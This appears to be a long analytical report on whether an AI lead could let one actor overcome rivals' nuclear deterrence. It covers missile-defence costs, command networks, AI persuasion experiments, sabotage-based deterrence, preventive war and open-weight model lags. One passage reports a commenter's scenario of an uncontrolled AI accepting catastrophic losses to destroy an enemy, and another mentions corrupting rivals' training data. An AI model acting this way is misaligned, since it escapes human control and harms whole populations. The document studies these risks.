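The United States is trying to build a much larger shield, called Golden Dome. In May 2025 President Trump said it would be ready within three years, cost $175 billion and protect the country "close to 100%" (The Spokesman-Review, *Defense panels still not clear on Golden Dome’s attributes*). The Pentagon now puts the cost at $185 billion. It aims for an initial capability by the summer of 2028 and a complete system in 2035 (DefenseScoop, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*, 2026).

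Golden Dome's future funding is uncertain. The programme has committed all it has received of the nearly $25 billion that Congress provided in 2025. For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon requested $17.1 billion in one-time spending and only $398 million through the regular budget. In August 2026, the programme's head, General Michael Guetlein, warned that it would probably end without additional funding, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth*. In November, Senate appropriators criticised the reliance on one-time spending, proposed adding $9.4 billion to the regular budget, and called for an independent cost estimate.

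The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prices policies for Congress, estimates that Golden Dome would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Interceptors in orbit make up about 70% of the purchase cost, according to MeriTalk's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years*. Guetlein called the estimate a "myth". Federal News Network's *Golden Dome cost estimate draws Pentagon pushback* (2026) explains that he and the CBO are pricing different systems. The CBO priced the one that Trump ordered in January 2025, because the programme office refused to meet CBO staff and tell them what it was building.

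Even the $1.2 trillion system could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack, according to the CBO report quoted in the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed*. The system that is built may have no interceptors in orbit. Twelve companies have agreements worth up to $3.2 billion to develop prototype interceptors, but Guetlein told lawmakers that the interceptors would not go into production if they proved unaffordable. On present plans, an American first strike on Russia would have to destroy nearly all of its nuclear forces without relying on missile defense to stop the rest, at least until 2035.

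### What it costs to cancel a missile

If an attacker's missile shield costs much more than the missiles it stops, the victim can defeat it by building more missiles. Strategists measure this with the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to offset each dollar the other spends. In an example from Pimpale, the victim's missile costs $1 million and the interceptor costs $10 million, so the attacker must spend ten dollars for every dollar the victim spends. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000 and the missile's cost stayed the same, the attacker would need to spend only ten cents.

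Pimpale predicts that AI will make military hardware about ten times cheaper, but the interceptor in his example becomes a hundred times cheaper. A tenfold cut would only make the interceptor cost the same as the missile. The result also depends on whether the victim's missiles become cheaper too.

| Case | Interceptor | Missile | Cost of cancelling $1 of missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pimpale's starting point | $10 million | $1 million | $10 |
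| Interceptors become 10 times cheaper | $1 million | $1 million | $1 |
| Interceptors become 100 times cheaper | $100,000 | $1 million | $0.10 |
| Interceptors become 100 times cheaper, missiles 10 times | $100,000 | $100,000 | $1 |
| Both become 100 times cheaper | $100,000 | $10,000 | $10 |

A hundredfold cut in the cost of an interceptor looks very hard, judging by the accounts of the two rocket companies that Pimpale's prediction is based on. Suppose a $10 million interceptor had the same cost breakdown as those companies. Even if AI eliminated every cost except production, production costs would have to fall by 97–98% to bring the total down to $100,000.

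These two companies may also be a poor guide to mass production. They build few rockets, so their development costs per rocket are high. A shield with tens of thousands of identical interceptors would have low development costs per interceptor even without AI, so AI would save less. Pimpale's argument is more persuasive for traditional military suppliers, because their prices cover extensive paperwork and the wages of staff with security clearances, whereas he points out that an AI system would need clearance only once.

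The example assumes one interceptor for each missile, which is far too few for a shield in orbit. If stopping one more Hwasong-18 in a salvo takes another 1,600 interceptors, they would cost $160 million even at $100,000 each. The American Physical Society estimates that an additional ICBM costs about $20 million, so the attacker would still spend eight times as much as the victim. The attacker would also have to replace about a fifth of the interceptors every year, because satellites in low orbits fail or fall back to Earth.

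Launching an interceptor on a Falcon 9 rocket would add about $2.5 million to its cost. That assumes the launch price given by Stein and colleagues and the American Physical Society's estimate that each interceptor weighs about 600 kilograms, including the equipment that keeps it working in space. Bringing the total cost of an interceptor in orbit down to $100,000 would require far cheaper rockets, such as SpaceX's Starship if it ever reaches Elon Musk's target of $20 a kilogram.

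The American Physical Society found that an attacker building an orbital shield against ten Hwasong-15s would have to spend roughly 1,000 times as much as the victim. That calculation used launch and hardware costs from 2012, and the society accepts that commercial methods might make the interceptors ten times cheaper or more. If AI then made them another ten times cheaper, the attacker would still have to spend about ten times as much as the victim. Pimpale is right that AI could change the economics of missile defence, but a tenfold saving would not reverse them for a shield in orbit.

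Pimpale assumes that the victim has no comparable AI, so its missiles stay expensive. But missiles and interceptors need similar engineering, and a victim only slightly behind in AI could make similar savings. If both sides' costs fall in the same proportion, the ratio of interceptor costs to missile costs does not change. The victim has also paid for its existing arsenal already, while the attacker has to build most of its shield from nothing.

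A rich attacker could afford a shield that cost more than the missiles it had to stop. Winter-Levy notes that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, so the United States could in principle outspend Russia even if the shield cost five times as much as the missiles. It could accept a much worse ratio against North Korea. But a shield takes years to build, and rivals could use that time to add missiles or decoys, or to attack the first interceptors in orbit before there were enough of them to work. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that a shield would probably not work on its own, but might stop the missiles that survived a strike on launchers and command posts.

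### Networks that carry the order to retaliate

An attacker could try to block the launch of the victim's missiles instead of stopping them in flight. A state's nuclear command network is the people, sensors and communications it uses to detect an attack, decide what to do and send orders to its forces. According to Lalwani, the American network has more than 150 systems, including radars, satellites that detect the heat of missile launches, and command posts on land and in aircraft.

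The main protection is redundancy. Several networks can carry the same order on different frequencies and with different software, and some parts do not use digital technology. Governments also try to isolate the most important systems from public networks so that a fault or intrusion on the internet cannot spread to them. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground. AI might help an attacker find such a bunker, but the bunker could probably survive a direct hit.

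Winter-Levy thinks cyber operations are the most plausible way for AI to threaten these networks, but also the hardest to assess. Governments would use AI to defend them too, and nobody outside government knows how well either side would do. An attacker could not safely rehearse against the real network, because the victim might mistake the rehearsal for the start of a war. He suggests interference might delay retaliation rather than prevent it, which would help the attacker only if it could destroy the remaining weapons in the extra time.

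Some countries have prepared to retaliate even if their leaders are dead or out of contact. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The letter may tell him to retaliate. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union had a system called Perimeter, or the Dead Hand, meant to launch retaliation automatically if it detected that the leadership had been destroyed. An attacker that cut off all communication in such a country might cause the retaliation it wanted to prevent.

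A government can also launch on warning, which means firing its missiles before the reported attack arrives. This protects its ability to give the order as well as its silos, but it has to decide how sure it must be that the alarm is real. Suppose that L is what a state would lose by waiting if the attack were real, and F is what it would lose by firing at a false alarm. If the warning has a probability q of being real, firing is better than waiting when

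q > F/(F + L).

If F is 99 and L is only 1 because the state trusts its submarines and communications to survive, the state should fire only when it is more than 99% sure it is under attack. If it begins to fear that it could not retaliate later, L might rise to 33, and the threshold would drop to 75%. A threat to a command network can therefore make a state quicker to fire, even if an attack on the network would have failed.

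Fear that AI could block retaliation might be enough to change how states behave. Pimpale expects governments that doubt their deterrent to enlarge their arsenals, shorten the time for decisions and rely more on launch on warning. An actor seeking a decisive advantage might therefore face a growing risk of nuclear war for years before it was strong enough to win one. Even an intruder who only wanted to gather information could cause a crisis, since the victim could not be sure of the intruder's purpose.

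### Retaliation without ballistic missiles

Even a perfect defence against ballistic missiles would leave other ways to deliver a nuclear weapon. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could supposedly travel thousands of miles to a coastal city, and a nuclear-powered cruise missile called Burevestnik. Countries could also use bombers or ordinary cruise missiles. Winter-Levy mentions that weapons could be hidden in the attacker's country before a war, much as Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia. Stopping all of these would take air defences, coastal defences and border controls as well as a missile shield.

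These methods also have weaknesses. A torpedo cannot reach a city far inland, and a bomber is slow. A weapon hidden abroad would have to stay secret for years, and its discovery could start a war. Better AI surveillance might make discovery more likely. But the victim would not need to use any one method on a large scale, because a few successful deliveries could destroy several cities.

Russia and China have already responded to American missile defence. According to the American Physical Society, Vladimir Putin presented several new weapons as answers to it, including Poseidon, Burevestnik and a large ICBM that can carry many warheads and decoys. China appears to be building hundreds of new missile silos and has tested a gliding weapon that can enter orbit. During the Cold War, fear of future defences was one reason the United States and the Soviet Union each deployed more than 10,000 strategic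 warheads.

*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) recommends preparing many different means of retaliation so that a single breakthrough is less likely to defeat them all. Improving existing weapons may be too slow. The United States began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031, and even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. Generous and colleagues say that the United States has developed but never deployed many options that lack the weaknesses of its present forces. They acknowledge that deploying these options could start an arms race.

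A desperate state could also threaten to use other weapons of mass destruction, such as biological weapons. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* includes these among the deterrents that might remain if nuclear weapons failed. However, a disease could spread back to the country that released it, so the threat would be believable mainly from a government that expected to lose everything anyway.

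An attacker might also avoid retaliation by hiding its identity. Generous and colleagues warn that AI could make some attacks impossible to trace, and a government cannot retaliate if it does not know who attacked it. Anonymity could help someone who wanted only to weaken a rival, but a conqueror would have to reveal himself when he started giving orders. Any victims that still had nuclear weapons would then know whom to threaten.

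### Attackers who can accept the losses

These means of retaliation deter an attacker only if it cares about what they would destroy. One commenter on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argued that an AI could accept losing 99% of its own side as long as it destroyed its enemy completely. Its machines could be spread over many places, and surviving computers could restore any copies it lost. The post's author replied that the same reasoning applies to governments. An actor that cares little about immediate damage needs a much smaller lead for an attack to look worthwhile, and automation could give leaders less reason to protect civilians.

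In the earlier example of bidding in nuclear risk, the stronger state would accept only about a 5% risk, because nuclear war would cost it 20 times what it hoped to gain. A ruler who did not care about his population might put the cost at only twice the gain. He would then accept a 33% risk, as much as a regime fighting for its survival would, even without the technology that premise 4 requires.

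The ruler would still value something that the victim could target. If his power depended on machines, the obvious targets would be data centres, power stations and chip factories, which are large, expensive and hard to hide. A backup copy of the AI would be useless without a computer to run it on, and he could not spread his whole industry over thousands of sites quickly or secretly. The victim could also threaten the ruler himself, although a deep enough bunker might protect him.

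Other countries would limit him too. A state that had lost nearly everything while defeating one rival would be at the mercy of those that had stayed out of the war, so the surviving 1% could not count on rebuilding without opposition, as the commenter assumed they could.

A person with obedient machines is therefore harder to deter than an elected government, which answers to people whose cities the victim could destroy. An AI that nobody controlled might be even harder to deter, and Generous and colleagues doubt that threats of retaliation would influence it at all. But if such an AI won, the person or state that built it would not gain power.

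## Gaining power over nuclear states without attacking their arsenals

Nuclear weapons protect a state against invasion, but they do much less to protect its trade or influence abroad. An actor far ahead in AI could therefore gain power over its rivals without attacking their arsenals. It might grow richer than all of them together, make demands that are each too small to justify a nuclear war, or persuade or mislead the people who would have to order retaliation. These methods don't require premise 4, but they take time, and rivals can act while the lead is still growing.

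### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson, a co-author of *AI-Enabled Coups*, asks whether the leading country in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. He also considers how, in the extreme case, one country could come to control more than 99% of world output. He calls the essay speculative and holds its conclusions lightly.

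With ordinary compound growth, this would take decades. Suppose the leader produces a quarter of the world's output and grows by 30% a year, while everyone else grows by 3%. Its share reaches half after about five years, 90% after 14 and 99% after about 25. Other countries would have to fail to copy its methods for all that time. If they copied them after two years and then also grew by 30%, the leader's share would stop rising at about 35%.

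Davidson's argument relies instead on superexponential growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising. This could happen if AI and robots did nearly all work, because more output would pay for more chips and robots, which would do more research and build more factories. If one economy follows the same path as another but L years behind, and output doubles every d years, the leader's economy is 2^(L/d) times as large as the follower's. As growth speeds up, d shrinks, so the gap widens even though the delay stays the same.

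| Output doubles every | Leader's size after a three-month lead | Leader's size after a one-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years (roughly today's pace) | 1% larger | 4% larger |
| 4 years | 4% larger | 19% larger |
| 1 year | 19% larger | 2 times as large |
| 3 months | 2 times as large | 16 times as large |
| 1 month | 8 times as large | 4,096 times as large |

To produce 99% of the two countries' combined output, the leader's economy would have to double between six and seven times during its lead. No economy has ever grown nearly that fast, and such growth could not last because land, energy and materials are finite. Once the leader's growth slowed, the follower would catch up, unless the leader had by then secured something the follower could not copy. Resources in space, which Davidson also examines, might be an example.

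The lead would shrink as the technology spread, but a commenter on Forethought's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expected leaks and spying to decline, because no human would know the important secrets once AI systems did the research. The commenter thought that even a small country with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow the world as long as nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. That is a big assumption, and the essay sets aside military intervention.

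Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that such wealth would bring power over a nuclear-armed state. The United States has a far larger economy than North Korea but has not been able to make it give up its nuclear programme. Fearon argues that even massive growth from AGI would not let a country take over a nuclear-armed opponent.

He is probably right about taking territory, provided the opponent's arsenal stays secure. But a country with 99% of the world's output would have little need for the opponent's land. It could buy the loyalty of the opponent's allies, hire its scientists and set the terms of trade everywhere else, so that the opponent's government kept control of its own territory but lost its influence abroad. It could also pay for a missile shield, for which cost is now a main obstacle, so growth might eventually lead back to premise 4.

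### Demands too small for a nuclear war

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes how a leading state could gain power step by step. In its example, the United States wants Taiwan to become independent of China. It builds up overwhelming conventional forces and uses sophisticated propaganda to convince the Chinese elite that a war over the island would end in an embarrassing defeat. Deniable automated attacks could also slow China's industry and military research, widening the American lead.

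Small demands are hard to resist, as the earlier formula for bidding in nuclear risk shows. If a state would lose 100 units of value in a nuclear war and 2 by giving in to a demand, it should accept no more than about a 2% risk of war to resist. Twenty-five such demands would take 50 units, and the state should have accepted a 33% risk to prevent that loss. A government that judged each demand separately could lose everything it cared about without ever finding resistance worth the risk.

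A government that sees the pattern can resist the first demand as strongly as it would resist all of them together. Even if each of 25 demands carries only a 2% risk of nuclear war, the whole series carries a risk of about 40%. The attacker also cannot easily tell which demand will trigger retaliation. According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, leaders' reactions depend on domestic politics, personal honour and fears for the regime, so a leader may tolerate serious harm and then respond violently to a minor provocation.

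In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) consider how much a state could gain while staying below the nuclear threshold. Nuclear powers already fight proxy wars without using nuclear weapons, and a state with AGI could start such wars with little fear of losing. If China had AGI, for example, the United States could hardly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. Goldstein and Salib conclude that, if deterrence holds, a state that loses an AI race can no longer police the world but can still defend its own territory.

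More than 180 countries have no nuclear weapons, so an actor that won every proxy war would gain enormous power. Fearon doubts that winning them would be so easy. He expects AI to help defenders more than attackers once several states have it, because better targeting is most dangerous to troops who have to cross open ground.

### Persuading or misleading leaders

A state that could persuade its rivals' leaders not to resist would not need to fight. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence so far on how persuasive AI is. It reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. The team released the study in June 2026 and revised it after contacting the participants again in September.

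In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The experiments were set up to help the best human persuaders do well, with incentives that included prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters also chose the issues and were paid for about eight hours of preparation.

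| Persuaders | Average shift compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition | 8.3 points |
| 43 of the same debaters, after eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 points |
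| AI systems (first two experiments) | 13.9 points |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It answered almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37.

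The fourth experiment tested behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

Neither task is much like deciding whether to go to war. The participants were volunteers who risked at most a pound, spoke to one stranger, and had no advisers to argue the other side. A head of government deciding whether to give up territory has staff, intelligence reports and usually firm views. The AI's advantage was somewhat smaller with participants who already knew the issue well (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 for those who knew less), and leaders know their vital interests very well.

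The effects also faded. Among the people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the donation experiment had no detectable effect on a new decision about whether to give. The fading matters less for an attacker who needs a leader to hesitate for an hour than for one who wants a government to accept a weaker position permanently.

An attacker would also need to persuade particular people reliably. Among participants who had initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human. If five officials each had an independent 48% chance of changing their minds, all five would do so less than 3% of the time, so one ruler who decides alone is an easier target than a cabinet.

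*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts that very persuasive AI would work well on an unaided leader but not on one with AI advisers, because the leader would trust the advisers more and the advisers would be arguing for what is true. Hackenburg and colleagues' results cast doubt on the second reason. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had lied. Trusted advisers might still help by answering the attacker's claims, but none of the experiments included such an adviser.

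Deception could also work without changing anyone's opinions. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a "fog of war machine" that would generate elaborate deceptions to hide a state's intentions. A government that did not realise it was losing its deterrent would not act to save it. But a confused government might mistake something harmless for an attack, so the deceiver would risk a nuclear response. Fearon thinks it fanciful that AI could persuade huge majorities to agree with whatever its owner wanted. He expects better propaganda to produce more distrust and division, which could weaken a rival without making it obey.

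### China, Russia and the smaller nuclear powers

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers whether the United States could use a large lead in AI to overcome each rival's deterrent, by these methods or by military ones. According to the paper, China could probably hold out. China has only about 600 warheads and fewer ways of delivering them than the United States or Russia, but it has its own AI industry. It could use AI to protect its leaders from manipulation, automate its factories and invent new weapons. As long as this left the United States unsure that a first strike would work, China would gain time to strengthen its forces further.

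Russia has a huge and varied nuclear arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI. If the United States and China filled their territory with factories that built more factories, Russia's economy and conventional forces would become obsolete unless someone supplied Russia with chips and advanced models. Its government might then collapse without a war, as the Soviet Union's did after a costly arms race with a richer opponent.

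On this view, the remaining nuclear powers are easier targets. They have fewer warheads, which makes them more vulnerable to a disarming strike and to missile defence, and most depend more on other countries. China, for example, has influence over North Korea because it controls much of that country's coal and food imports.

These verdicts are one writer's judgements and assume extremely fast growth. The history behind them is also less encouraging for a would-be world ruler than it may seem. When the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia kept the nuclear arsenal and no foreign state gained control of Russia. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite depending on China. The last group includes Britain and France, which are already US allies, and India, the world's most populous country.

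A nuclear-armed government facing decline might also become reckless. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a weak state could threaten to set off a hidden stockpile in a remote place and cause a nuclear winter, which no missile shield could prevent. Carrying out the threat would be suicidal, so few would believe it over a trade dispute, but they might believe it from a regime about to lose power.

### Why a rival might attack early

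A declining state could also launch a preventive attack, striking before the gap becomes too wide because it expects its opponent to be stronger later. The political scientist Robert Powell showed in 2006 that shifting power can cause such a war even when both sides know each other's strength and aims. The rising state might gladly promise to be generous later, but once it is strong enough, nothing forces it to keep the promise. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies this problem to AI.

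In a simplified example, two states divide an income of 100 a year for two years. The winner of a war takes all remaining income, and fighting costs each side 20. The declining state has a 70% chance of winning a war this year, so attacking is worth 0.7 × 200 − 20 = 120 to it. To keep the peace, the rising state can offer at most this year's entire 100. If the declining state's chance of winning falls to 10% next year, fighting would then cost it more than it could expect to win, so the rising state would not need to offer it anything. Peace is therefore worth at most 100 to the declining state, so it attacks.

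Both states would be better off avoiding war if the declining state received 125 over the two years, since the rising state can expect only 40 from a war. But 25 of that would be due next year, when the rising state would have no reason to hand it over. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 50%, it could still insist on 30 next year. Peace would then be worth 130 to the declining state, so it would not attack. The danger of war therefore comes from large, sudden shifts in power.

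Nuclear weapons also deter this kind of attack. If war this year reduced the declining state's payoff by 150 instead of 20, attacking would have a negative payoff. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States attacked neither country, but in 2025 it bombed nuclear sites in Iran, which had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

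A state that cannot risk war might still try to stop the shift in power by sabotaging the AI project that is causing it. Patell and Guest note that experts disagree widely about how likely preventive conflict is. Karl Mueller, a contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more than what it can do. He adds that China might prefer to let American companies do the research, then steal the results and put them to better use, in which case destroying the research would defeat that plan.

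### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Any state that seems about to gain dominance through AI, or to lose control of a superintelligence, must expect its rivals to disable the project. They believe this already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

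A rival would start with spying, then move to covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. If that failed, it could openly attack data centres or their power supply with cyberweapons and then missiles. The last step would be to threaten targets unrelated to AI. Data centres are hard to protect because one above ground cannot withstand a hypersonic missile, while one deep underground takes three to five times as long to build and could push a project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. Saboteurs could also strike during construction.

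In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney divides the prediction into three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the rival. He gives a 70% probability that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three claims are true. The result would be 39% if each estimate were ten percentage points higher, and 15% if each were ten points lower.

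One difficulty is that China has to see the danger coming. Delaney expects it to watch American projects closely, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that a single unknown flaw in a phone or an office messaging program is enough to spy on most AI companies. But Delaney also reports that many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. A sudden breakthrough could also surprise even a well-informed government, because spies can report what a model does now but not what it will make possible in two years.

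AI development also has no clear equivalent of a missile launch. The leader could add computing power gradually without giving its rival an obvious moment to act, just as it could with a series of small demands. Delaney replies that an unclear limit can still deter. Russia does not know exactly which intrusion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably intrude more often if it were sure that NATO countries would never shoot. China could also show where its limits were by starting with minor sabotage and increasing the pressure.

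Escalation is the most serious objection. The United States might treat an attack on its data centres as an act of war, particularly since its economy and armed forces depend on them. Starting with cyberattacks would leave time to negotiate, but threats are least able to prevent this kind of attack, because the attacker can hope to stay hidden. Mueller points out that threatening to retaliate in kind would not deter a state that is losing the race, because it would gladly sacrifice its own weaker AI projects to destroy the leader's. The United States would have to threaten something worse, and China might doubt that it would carry out such a threat in response to sabotage.

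The proposal also depends on imperfect security, because rivals must be able to spy on and sabotage one another's projects. Delaney therefore lists weaker cybersecurity among the policies that a supporter of this kind of deterrence might favour. But Hendrycks and colleagues also want developers to keep terrorists from stealing advanced models. Agreed inspections would let rivals monitor one another without helping thieves, but they require cooperation between states that are threatening each other.

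The threat of sabotage could make racing less attractive. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the payoffs that supporters of a race assume. Each state receives 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it receives 4 and the other receives nothing, so each state does better by racing whatever the other does. But if a state racing alone has a 50% chance of provoking an attack that leaves it with −2, racing alone is worth only 1 on average. A state should then hold back if it expects its rival to hold back, but still race if it expects its rival to race. The paper rejects the assumption that a rival is certain to race, and argues that states can influence each other's choice through cooperation and perhaps carefully designed deterrence.

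### Promising restraint

The leader could also try to convince its rivals that it would not use its advantage to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might do this and why it would be hard. A public promise gives critics grounds to attack a government that breaks it. But American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and a state that dominated the world would care less about its reputation abroad.

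Making a sacrifice in advance to show peaceful intent would not help much either. Suppose a peaceful state would give up something worth up to 10 to avoid a preventive war, and an aggressive state, which hopes to dominate everyone later, would give up something worth up to 100. The aggressive state would match any sacrifice the peaceful one was willing to make, so other states could not use it to tell them apart. Even sincere leaders may change their minds when they gain so much power, or lose office to people with other aims.

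Patell and Guest therefore look for losses that the United States would suffer only if it broke its word. It could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host country could then destroy the chips if the United States attacked a rival. But the value of the assets at risk would have to keep up with economic growth. Assets worth 10% of annual output today would be worth only about 0.3% of it after output had doubled five times. An aggressive state might also seize the chips by force.

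Other options would limit what the AI can do. Developers could train American systems to respect other countries' sovereignty, and Congress could tighten its control over first strikes and covert action. Rivals would struggle to verify such limits, because they would have to rule out a secret data centre running an unrestricted model. Limits that depend on Congress or public opinion would also be weak if the president could already govern through obedient AI systems.

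Patell and Guest accept that these measures would probably fail to reassure a rival that was certain of American dominance and hostility, but real governments are less certain. Suppose a rival sees a 50% chance that AI can make dominance possible, a 50% chance that the United States would then achieve it, and a 50% chance that it would use that dominance to destroy the rival's government. The combined risk is 12.5%. Reassurance that lowered the last figure to 20% would reduce the combined risk to 5%, which might be enough to prevent a war. The promise would also only have to last until the rival caught up or found some other protection.

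### Lead times and building times

During the Cold War, new weapons arrived slowly enough for each side to respond. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a scenario in which the United States suddenly acquired modern intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear-powered submarines. Each side would have had a strong reason to strike first. The danger of a lead in AI therefore depends on whether the lead lasts long enough for the leader to build something decisive, and on what rivals can build in the meantime.

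| Measure | Who would need it | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Sending more submarines to sea and moving launchers out of their garrisons | Rival | Days or weeks |
| Covering launcher routes with mesh and cloth | Rival | Months |
| Filling the oceans with sensors | Leader | Two to four years, with much better AI |
| Building a national missile shield | Leader | Three years as first promised for Golden Dome; about ten on current plans |
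| Designing and deploying a new missile | Rival | Under five years for the first American Minuteman (1958–1962) |
| Building new submarines | Rival | At least five to seven years; eleven for the first Columbia-class submarine |

Pimpale estimated the figures for sensors and launcher routes, and the five to seven years that new submarines would take. On this timetable, a lead of six months is too short for the leader to build a shield or an ocean-wide sensor network. It could use only methods that need little construction, such as cyberattacks, propaganda or better analysis of the satellite images it already has. The rival could not build new submarines in that time either, but it could send the ones it has to sea. With a lead of five years, the leader could finish its sensors before the rival's new submarines were ready.

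AI could also shorten building times. If a project normally takes T years and AI speeds up the work by a factor of s, a leader with a lead of L years can finish in time only if T/s is less than L. A three-year project would have to be sped up by a factor of more than six to fit into a six-month lead. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that automated research could compress a decade of AI progress into one year. But shipyards and launch sites would still have only one year to work, so the leader might have excellent designs long before it had the weapons.

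*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear deterrence mainly gives a state time, which is of little use unless the state can develop AI or obtain it elsewhere. For a state that can do neither, a slow race might only postpone defeat.

Experts disagree about whether faster progress would make war more likely. In the volume she contributed to with Fearon and Mueller, Sarah Kreps argues that a long period of uncertainty about who is ahead is the greater danger, and that a faster and more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage argues that speed makes companies and governments neglect safety, and warns that a state which thinks it is about to lose its deterrent may feel compelled to strike first. Powell's logic partly supports both, because a faster shift in power gives a rival a stronger reason to attack but less time to notice and prepare. Delaney similarly argues that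 if AI progress is very fast, China may notice too late, and if it is very slow, the United States may never gain a decisive lead. The danger of a preventive attack is therefore probably greatest if the shift in power takes between several months and a few years.

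## Whether openly available agents help one actor or its rivals

A leading state frightens its rivals because it has AI that they lack. Developers could narrow that gap by publishing their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it responds. Open AI agents run on models with published weights, so anyone with the hardware can use and change them. They would strengthen the leading state's rivals, but also criminals, terrorists and would-be dictators.

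### Absolute and relative power

An actor's absolute power is what it can do with its tools, and its relative power is what it can do against others who have the same tools. A gang that gains 1,000 capable agents can do far more than before, but it may find it harder to escape arrest if the police gain a million.

Suppose a small group and a state run the same open model, and the state has 1,000 times as much computing power. If the group can run 1,000 agents, the state can run a million. The agents are equally skilled, and neither actor needs a supplier's permission to run them. But the open model gives the group no extra chips, energy, factories, territory or soldiers, and the state can send police to seize the group's computers.

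The value of extra agents depends on the task. When work consists of separate cases, such as watching suspects or checking tax returns, the state can do 1,000 times as much of it. When the task is to find one answer, such as a flaw in a program, the state's advantage depends on how hard the answer is to find. If each agent makes one attempt and has a probability q of succeeding, the chance that at least one of n agents succeeds is

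1 − (1 − q)^n.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Group with 1,000 agents | State with a million agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Over 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 63% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.001% | 1% |

The group does as well as the state on easy problems and hardly ever solves the hard ones. These figures assume that the attempts succeed or fail independently. Copies of one model often fail on the same problems, so the state would gain less from its extra agents than the table suggests.

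Open agents can therefore give a small group much more absolute power but little relative power. A rival state gains more. Suppose the leading state has 1,000 times as many chips as the group and twice as many as a rival state, and its private model does twice as much work per chip as any public one. It can then do 2,000 times as much work as the group and four times as much as the rival. If the private model became public, these ratios would fall to 1,000 and two. The group still could not match the leader, but the rival might catch up by buying more chips. For a country such as Russia, which lacks both chips and advanced models, an open release would supply only the models.

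The leader might also soon pull ahead again. It could use its extra computing power to train the open model further and keep the improved version secret.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It used an index that combines results from many tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared cyber skills alone and put the lag at four to seven months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two later results.

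| What the tests measured | Source | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Overall capability | Epoch AI, October 2025 | 3 months |
| Overall capability | Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cyber skills, for models released in January–September 2025 | AISI | 6–10 months |
| Cyber skills, for two models released in 2026 | AISI, July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | Epoch AI, September 2026 | About 7 months |
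| Cyber skills | Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

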